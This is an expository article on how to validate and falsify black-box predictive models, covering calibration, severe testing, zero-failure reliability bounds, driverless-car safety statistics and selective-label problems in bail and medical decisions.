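# Falsifiability and validation of black-box predictive models in safety-critical decisions

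## What a predictive model claims and what could refute it

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a case and returns a forecast, usually the probability of some event. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may soon deteriorate, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Some are too complex to follow. A neural network may combine millions of fitted numbers, and even its builders cannot explain in useful terms why one patient scored higher than another. Others are secret, and these can be as simple as a one-page formula that a company sells but refuses to publish. Publishing a model would solve only the problem of secrecy. In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, the statisticians Rodu and Baiocchi (2020) observe that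 people justify black boxes of both kinds by pointing to how well past predictions matched what happened. Outcome validation means judging a model only by comparing its predictions with outcomes observed later.

Suppose a hospital's model puts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 8%. If the patient develops sepsis, that doesn't refute the forecast, because an 8% risk allows for it. If the patient stays well, that gives the forecast little support, because a forecast of 2% or 20% would have fit the outcome about as well. It is also unclear whether the patient has one true risk for the number to match. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. That number presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors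 who grouped women differently could have reached another number. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, examined several conceptions of individual risk and found all of them unsatisfactory to some degree.

The forecast can be tested over many patients. Among 1,000 patients given a risk of 8%, about 80 should develop sepsis, and if 200 do, the model is wrong about that group. Statisticians call the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies calibration. Höltgen stresses that it concerns how many events occur, not which ones. Outcomes from many patients can also settle a disagreement between two models. If one predicts 8% and the other 20% for the same large group of patients, they cannot both be right. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that outcomes can reveal this even though the data never determine any single patient's probability.

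### Four claims made for a model

A hospital that buys the sepsis model relies on several claims at once, and different observations would refute them.

The accuracy claim is that the model predicts well on a stated population, such as adults admitted to one hospital in one year. A fresh sample from that population refutes the claim if predicted and observed frequencies differ by more than chance allows. Outcome validation is the right way to test this claim, though it needs very many cases when the failures that matter are rare.

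The transfer claim is that the model will stay accurate somewhere else, or next year. Only data from the new place or time can refute it directly. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model of obstructed coronary arteries built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it overestimated risk and spread its estimates too widely. Calibration can also vary within one country. According to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, the British heart-risk model QR4 was well calibrated in England but somewhat miscalibrated in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For those three nations, researchers had only family doctors' records, which may explain part of the difference.

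The benefit claim is that decisions made with the model turn out better than decisions made without it. Refuting it requires comparing similar patients treated with and without the model and finding that those treated with it fare no better. A well-calibrated model can fail this test because doctors had already spotted the patients it flags or have no useful treatment to offer them. People disagree about whether a successful trial removes the need to explain the model.

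The reasons claim is that the model relies on the right features, such as signs of infection rather than the fact that a doctor has already ordered a blood culture. Good predictions do not establish this, since the order and the infection usually occur together. A forecast that changes when someone alters only the order would refute the claim, as would one that stays the same when someone alters the signs of infection. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with two sealed gearboxes, one with three gears and the other with five, whose wheels respond identically to the crank. Someone who records only the movements of the crank and wheel can predict both boxes' behavior perfectly without learning which box has three gears and which has five.

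### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy has two parts, ranking and calibration. The usual score for ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every predicted risk would not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but calibration depends on their size. The table shows three invented models applied to ten patients, two of whom develop sepsis.

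| Patients | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | sepsis | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | stayed well | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | stayed well | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Expected cases (2 occurred) | | 6.6 | 2 | 2 |
| AUROC | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

There are 16 ways to pair a patient who had sepsis with one who stayed well. Model A ranks the patient with sepsis higher in all 16 pairs, but its risks add up to 6.6 expected cases when only 2 occurred. Model B gives every patient a 20% risk, which is exactly the observed rate, but it doesn't help decide whom to watch because every pair is tied. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Model C orders 10 pairs correctly and ties on the other 6, and its predicted risks match the observed frequencies.

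Models in real use can also rank people well but misestimate their risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom that compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. Choosing by AUROC alone would therefore have meant adopting the worse model and selecting nearly twice as many men for treatment. Poor calibration can be easy to correct. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, a Framingham model for high blood pressure ranked people about as well as newly built models did but overestimated their risk, and a simple recalibration fixed this without changing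 the ranking.

Good calibration does not guarantee a high AUROC either. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people in whom events occurred at exactly the rates that a risk score assigned. The AUROC was only 0.67 when the scores followed a bell curve, but 0.93 when they bunched near 0 and 100%. The AUROC therefore reflects how widely risks vary in the population as well as how good the model is, and van Dalen concludes that doctors should judge risk tools by calibration. But judging Model B by calibration alone would miss its problem unless the standard were much stricter: predictions would have to match observed frequencies for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. Even for an ordinary calibration curve, they mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, which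 means 2,500 patients at an event rate of 8%.

### Falsifiability and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that Einstein's relativity met this standard because it implied that massive bodies deflect light, a prediction that was highly improbable under the Newtonian physics of the day and that the observations of 1919 could have shown to be false. Psychoanalysis did not meet it, because Popper could conceive of no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalytic theory. Popper insisted on specifying in advance what observation would show a claim to be false. A single counterexample logically refutes a universal law, but in practice it is never enough, because the observation may itself be mistaken. Probability statements raise a further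 difficulty, which Popper acknowledged, because no series of patient outcomes, however strange, strictly contradicts a forecast of 8% risk.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) that bare falsifiability is both too strong and too weak, because our most impressive theories are not deductively falsifiable and any crazy theory that someone had refuted would count as scientific. In *Severe Testing* (2026), she counts data as evidence for a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false. A test that meets the second condition is severe, and how severe it is depends on the error in question. Suppose the hospital accepts the 8% forecasts if at most 13 of 100 such patients develop sepsis. If the true rate were 25%, the forecasts would pass less than 1% of the time, so a pass is good evidence against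 an error that large. If the true rate were 10%, they would pass nearly 90% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence against an error that small.

Mayo's book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) has a medical example of a test with almost no severity. Between 2007 and 2010, Duke University enrolled more than 100 patients in clinical trials based on a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given patient. A student had warned of problems with the cross-validation, which checks a model on cases held out from its training. The developers had removed over half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, researchers at another cancer centre, kept the training and test cases apart, the predictions were no better than chance. The original agreement between model and data was no evidence that the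 model worked, because the procedure would have produced the same agreement for a useless model.

Anyone who can run a black-box model on new cases and record the outcomes can refute a claim about its accuracy without looking inside it. Critics who sometimes call black boxes unfalsifiable are therefore mistaken where accuracy is concerned. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are highly accurate. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that this record seems enough to justify believing the model's next prediction.

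A class of models can be unfalsifiable in one technical sense. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) links falsifiability to whether the class can fit every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels to a set of cases. If it can, no labeling of those cases could refute it. But training selects one model from the class and fixes its parameters, and that model makes definite predictions that can turn out wrong.

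The charge of unfalsifiability has more force against claims that a model will transfer to new settings or that it predicts for the right reasons. "It will work in other hospitals" specifies no hospital, date or size of error, so a defender can treat every failure as a special case. "It looks at the right things" cannot be tested if the owner lets nobody alter an input and rerun the model. Both claims can become falsifiable if they are stated precisely and testers have enough access. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) shows how to make a related claim falsifiable, that a model predicts what its makers intended. Under this approach, an admissions model should predict acceptable measures of student success better than it predicts an applicant's gender or race. The test compares the model's errors on each, and a model that violates the requirement will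 very probably not pass. In the worked example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Not passing is inconclusive, because a model that meets the requirement may also not pass.

### When outcomes alone are enough

Rodu and Baiocchi trace the reliance on outcome validation to prediction contests such as the Netflix Prize, in which all entrants get the same fixed data, the same task and the same scoring rule, and the organisers hold back some cases for the final ranking. A contest of this sort can show that one algorithm beat another on those data. It gives no ground for expecting the same on data that nobody has collected yet. The alternative, which they call model-reasoning, is to examine the model's structure before anyone uses it, as when an expert checks that each coefficient in a regression points in a plausible direction. They hold that outcomes alone are enough only if the problem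 has four features:

- Measurement: after deployment, someone can compare the predictions with what happened. An automated symptom checker fails here from a patient's point of view, because its whole purpose is to avoid making the actual diagnosis.
- Adaptability: people can correct the algorithm in time for the correction to matter. Lessons from one presidential election may be useless by the next, when voters' priorities have shifted.
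- Resilience: the people concerned can tolerate the errors that accumulate along the way.
- Agnosis: they can also tolerate an algorithm whose workings conflict with what they know or value.

Online shopping recommendations generally have all four, but predictions of reoffending fall short on most of them. A court cannot learn whether a defendant it jailed would have reoffended, a false alarm takes away someone's freedom, and defendants can reasonably demand a better justification than a high score. Rodu and Baiocchi imagine a court that picks its algorithm by contest. Company A wins with an algorithm too complex for anyone to follow, Company B comes second with a secret one, and Company C comes third with a linear regression it is willing to publish. The court chooses A. On their analysis, A probably has to be ruled out, B is asking the court to trust the company's internal reasoning, and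 only C lets outsiders debate beforehand how the algorithm will behave.

Under the strict rule, a problem that lacks even one feature requires model-reasoning, so the sepsis model would fail on resilience alone. Rodu and Baiocchi soften the rule by treating the features as matters of degree. To sort 44,792 Facebook posts by members of the US Congress, researchers at the Pew Research Center labelled about 500 by hand, trained a classifier, and spot-checked a handful of the rest. That seems acceptable because a mistake would have hurt nobody. But the framework sets no thresholds, and its result depends on who has a say. For example, an administrator who sees thousands of triage cases can measure and correct for errors, but each patient gets only one prediction.

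### Observing and intervening

A good study design can sometimes make measurement possible even when some outcomes can't be observed. Rodu and Baiocchi describe a website that can show each visitor one of three advertisements. Its owners never see what a visitor would have bought after seeing the other two. If they assign the advertisements partly by chance, so that every visitor could have received any of them, they can still compare average sales. Baiocchi and Rodu (2021), in *Reasoning Using Data*, classify randomised trials as "warranted reasoning", which they distinguish from reasoning about models or about outcomes.

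In an intervention, such as random assignment, someone sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the system as it was to see what changes. Observing the variable without setting it can give a very different answer. For example, hospital patients on oxygen die more often than patients breathing unaided, so a model can rightly predict a higher risk of death when the record mentions oxygen. But taking the oxygen away would not save anyone. Oxygen goes with severe illness in the records because doctors give it to severely ill patients, whereas under an intervention, who gets oxygen would no longer depend on how ill they are.

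Economics has a well-known example of the same confusion. In almost a century of data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. This seemed to imply that governments could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting permanent inflation. *Gears vs Behavior* recounts that when central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it and changed their behaviour, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were high together for several years. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the breakdown from models of how individuals form expectations and act on them.

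Observation is enough to test the accuracy claim. The benefit claim concerns the effect of giving doctors the model or withholding it. To test the reasons claim, the tester intervenes on the model. The tester can delete a blood culture order from a patient's record, run the model again and compare the two forecasts, whereas nobody can rerun the patient's day without the order. The edited record still has to describe a possible patient, since a culture result with no culture order would test the model on a case that never arises. A tester with access to the network itself can also leave the record unchanged and change a value inside the model.

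## How much failure-free experience a safety claim needs

When the failures that matter are rare, often the only evidence for an accuracy claim is that the system has run for some time without failing. A short calculation shows which failure rates a failure-free record of a given length rules out.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances on the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

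p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 failure-free trials, or 0.3% after 1,000.

To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. This is a severe test of the claim, because a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at least a 95% chance of failing during those trials. The hospital's sepsis model would have to catch 2,995 cases of sepsis in a row, which would take more than 37,000 patients if 8% of them develop sepsis. A single miss in n cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 4,700 cases in total. Even a system that fails only once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing the test, because it could fail at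 least once in 2,995 trials.

A claim of less than one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours by the same formula. One machine running continuously would take about 342,000 years to accumulate them.

### Why testing cannot reach aviation's standard

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from civil aviation, where it is the usual limit on catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this low rate implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

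The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to demonstrate such reliability. Software does not wear out. It fails when an input triggers a fault already in the program, and because those inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures look random. In their example, a program is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

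Developers normally fix each bug they find, so Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how fast a program improves as bugs are removed. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which removing successive bugs had cut one program's failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

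Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only if at least two of them err on the same input. Suppose each version fails once in a million inputs and receives one input per second. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. If the versions tend to fail together, the risk of system failure could be as high as 1% per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Some inputs are hard, so one version's failure suggests that the others may fail too. Testing cannot rule out joint failures at the level aviation requires. If they happened once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably reveal none.

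Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but handle each one quickly, because a short test can then cover centuries of use. On their figures, a program with one input a day and a test time of a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Many predictive models are also quick to test. A hospital could run years of stored records through its sepsis model overnight, but a replayed case counts as a trial only if someone knows the right answer.

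### What a clean record adds to prior belief

The zero-failure bound uses only the trial results, although people usually also know something about how a system was built. Littlewood and Strigini therefore use Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. They assume that an assessor with no prior evidence considers all failure rates equally likely. For that assessor, the chance that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of another million.

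They then calculate what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after the same 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor must already put that chance at 46%, so almost all of the final confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test.

Such a strong belief would need evidence of its own. A company might cite its development method, which has produced only reliable systems so far. Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next project will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n projects. Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fail, which is far too high for a system that must almost never fail.

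*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a later method for assessors who have some prior evidence but cannot justify a probability for every possible failure rate. The assessor commits to a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this system fails at most once in 10,000 trials". The method considers every set of prior probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the safety claim the least support after the trials.

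Suppose the claim is that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. The least favourable case puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the assessor's statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because among the rates that would make the claim false, this one is the most likely to produce a clean record. After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is:

0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

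An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the claim reaches 95% after 830 failure-free trials. Starting from 50% would take 3,270 trials, which is more than the zero-failure bound requires. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's prior beliefs, whereas the 95% in the zero-failure bound is how often a system whose failure rate is exactly at the claimed limit would fail the test.

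The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated. It accepts the 90% as given, so the assessor needs grounds for that number other than the trials. It still assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate is constant. It also makes the aviation standard only slightly easier to meet. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10 billion hours would still need 830 million failure-free hours to become 95% confident that it is below one in a billion.

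The avionics software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote call for good development practice but set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show that a program met one. Britain's nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 failure-free trials can support a claim at that limit.

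### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles by 2016.

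Real cars will crash, which makes the required distances much longer. To estimate a failure rate to within 20%, researchers need to see about 96 failures. At the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three outcomes, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
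|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers would need other evidence, such as simulation, where testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them. For neural networks, some researchers are also trying to estimate the probability of rare outputs from the model's internals. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. Driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep a crash from becoming fatal, and crash rates take far fewer miles to establish. This works only if crashes are fatal about as often in driverless cars as in cars driven by people,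 which a count of crashes cannot measure.

No self-driving fleet known in 2016 had even 100 cars. By June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were adding about 4 million a week. That total is more than every distance in the table's injury and crash columns, and slightly less than the smallest distance in the deaths column.

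Over those miles, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the company's figure of 3.77 for human drivers. Its researchers based the human figure on police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where the cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that the cars used, excluding freeways. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population but a robotaxi's collision usually involves only one from Waymo's fleet. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raised the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

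Without the last step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%, rather than 82%. The comparison is with all human driving, including drunk drivers and old cars, and the researchers lacked the data to adjust for time of day. The 82% is therefore evidence that the cars do better than the present mix of drivers on those streets, but not that they do better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

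An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that the robotaxis had a higher crash rate than human drivers only in Austin. Waymo's own data to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both findings can be right, since the institute studied an earlier period and counted all police-reportable crashes.

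Injury crashes are common enough for the data to show a clear difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's figures imply about 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the company reports a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The range is wider, from 85% to 99%, but even the low end is a large reduction.

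At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record of no deaths would therefore fall just short of the 95% standard, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The national rate is also only a rough standard for city taxis, because it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles, and it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If the cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are less deadly than human drivers, and Waymo will reach that distance in about a year and a half at its present pace.

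### When past miles stop counting

All these calculations treat the miles as repeated trials of one system under fixed conditions, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long failure-free run of the changed program can show that it did not. Strictly, the count of miles should restart with every release. A release that ran across the whole fleet for two months would cover about 35 million miles. That is more than enough to detect a return to the human injury rate, but even at the human death rate, those miles would probably include no deaths. Waymo approves releases using a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the release is safe enough, rather than relying on the crash record.

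Pooling the releases is reasonable if most updates change little. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction at 220 million. These steady results seem to support that assumption, but the totals are cumulative, so a recent change could be hard to see. If the crash rate had doubled over the latest 51 million miles, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

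New roads are a bigger problem, because a program can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% doesn't measure how the cars perform there. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered one active construction closure on US Route 101, and that another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. Cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the restrictions and corrections that followed had not solved the problem. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide after the ban. The ban is compatible with the crash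 record, because a car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone doesn't add to the injury count, however much it endangered the workers there.

The three cars also show why the independence assumption matters. If each car had a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a closure, the chance that three given cars would all enter the same one would be one in a billion. A shared cause is far more likely, because cars with the same software were facing the same unusual scene. Trials in a failure-free record can be dependent too, because a fleet that drives the same streets every day adds miles much faster than it encounters new situations. Suppose cars pass construction sites 3,000 times without a mistake, but in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together. The record then contains only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

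Shared faults can also suddenly end a long record of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

California will keep the restriction in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. By the zero-failure bound, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 different closures without a mistake to show that they enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo cannot gather this evidence on California's freeways. It could stage closures on a test track or simulate them, but those trials are useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble the closures its cars will encounter on the road.

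## Outcomes that are never observed or only approximated

The calculations for rare failures assume that the outcome of every case is known, which isn't true in a bail court. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and a risk model may help by forecasting whether the defendant will fail to appear in court. The court can observe that outcome only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the term selective labels for outcomes that can be observed only if an earlier decision let the case proceed. Similarly, banks don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid a loan, and employers don't learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

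### The range that the data allow

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 fail to appear. The failure rate among released defendants is 20%, but the rate if judges had released everyone depends on what the 300 in jail would have done. It could be anywhere from 14% (140 in 1,000), if all 300 would have appeared, to 44% (440 in 1,000), if none would have. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width of 30 percentage points is the share of defendants in jail.

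The range of possible failure-to-appear rates is widest for the defendants a model rates as riskiest, if judges jail most of them. Suppose the model gives 100 defendants a 60% risk of failing to appear, judges jail 80 of them, and 6 of the other 20 fail to appear. The observed rate of 30% does not refute the forecast, because if judges had released all 100, anywhere from 6 to 86 could have failed to appear, including the 60 the model predicted.

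Analysts usually narrow the range by assuming that jailed and released defendants with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to fail to appear, which lets them estimate the missing outcomes from similar released defendants. One approach in lending skips this estimation and tests a model only on loans that the bank granted. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that this can be very misleading.

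The assumption fails if judges act on information missing from the data. A judge who hears a defendant threaten to flee will probably jail him, even if his record looks the same as that of someone who was released. The bail decisions in *Triage Score* (2026) are unusual because Utah judges made the first decision from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files.

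Complete records still don't help with defendants whom no judge releases. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) note in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. They propose substituting the experts' judgment for the missing outcomes wherever experts almost always agree. They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to investigate. The method made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that workers almost always dismissed. In a partly simulated version with many such calls, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on them, and testing it on the observed cases did not reveal the problem. The method assumes that experts are right when they agree,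 but they could also agree because they share a prejudice.

### Testing a model on a lenient judge's cases

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and courts often assign cases to them at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues use both facts in a method called contraction. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 700. To compare a model with the strict judge, an analyst proceeds as follows:

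1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. Suppose 207 of them failed to appear.
2. Rank the 900 by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had jailed them. This leaves 700, the number that the strict judge released.
4. Count the failures among those 700 and compare them with the strict judge's.

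If 90 of the 200 removed defendants failed to appear, 117 failures remain, compared with 140 for the strict judge. The release rates have to match because anyone can reduce failures by jailing more people. With caseloads this small, chance alone would produce a gap of 23 or more about one time in eight, so the result is only suggestive.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants. Random assignment makes this likely, and *Leniency Designs* (2025) adds that shift rotations can be as good as random. The manual also requires that the choice of judge affect outcomes only through the decision under study. A judge who sends reminders to released defendants would violate this, because more of them would appear in court even if the judge released the same people. Judges also don't fully control who goes home. When a judge sets bail, defendants who cannot raise the money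 may stay in jail (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

Contraction avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done, but it tests the model only as an extra filter on the lenient judge's decisions. The 100 defendants whom that judge jailed stay in jail throughout, possibly for reasons missing from the model's data. Suppose the model on its own would release 60 of them and instead jail 60 whom the judge released, 15 of whom failed to appear. It would then have 102 known failures, plus 0 to 60 among the 60 defendants whom only the model would release, since nobody observed their outcomes. The total could be anywhere from 102 to 162, so the model might be better or worse than the strict judge. Contraction also can't test a model at a higher release rate than the most lenient judge's.

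*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied bail in New York City. In its simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. To get these figures, the researchers estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. They also used a method called contraction, under which algorithms did better than some judges. The simulated gains also depend on courts following the ranking, and they leave out anything else a judge might reasonably care about.

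Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what can be learned in general from differences between judges. Without strong assumptions, these differences narrow the possible range of the failure rate. The strict judge's cases put the failure rate under universal release between 14% and 44%, while the lenient judge's cases put it between 20.7% and 30.7%. Because cases are randomly assigned, the narrower range applies to both judges' cases.

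An exact figure requires assuming that defendants' risk is unrelated to how differently the judges would treat them, which Chen and colleagues consider too strong an assumption. In the example, the lenient judge released 200 more defendants than the strict judge and had 67 more failures, a rate of 33.5%. Under the assumption, this would be the rate for all defendants, but leaving chance aside, that rate cannot exceed 30.7%. The assumption fails because the defendants whom only a lenient judge would release are riskier than average.

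A randomised trial can solve part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) analyses a trial in which judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature, with a risk score in some cases and without it in others. Suppose defendants who are released on a signature and then fail to appear make up 14% of cases without the score and 12% with it. Because randomisation makes the two groups alike, judges with the score must have demanded cash from 2 more defendants per 100 cases who would have failed to appear if released on a signature. This follows even if the total number of such defendants is unknown. The trial gives much less information about how the score would do without a judge, because the score alone did not determine the decision in any group.

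### When treatment decisions remove the outcome

Many patients who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients at one American hospital. It treats the outcome as known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered well enough to leave hospital conscious. Among the other 1,429 patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could judge their recovery. The recovery rate under continued treatment could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 86%.

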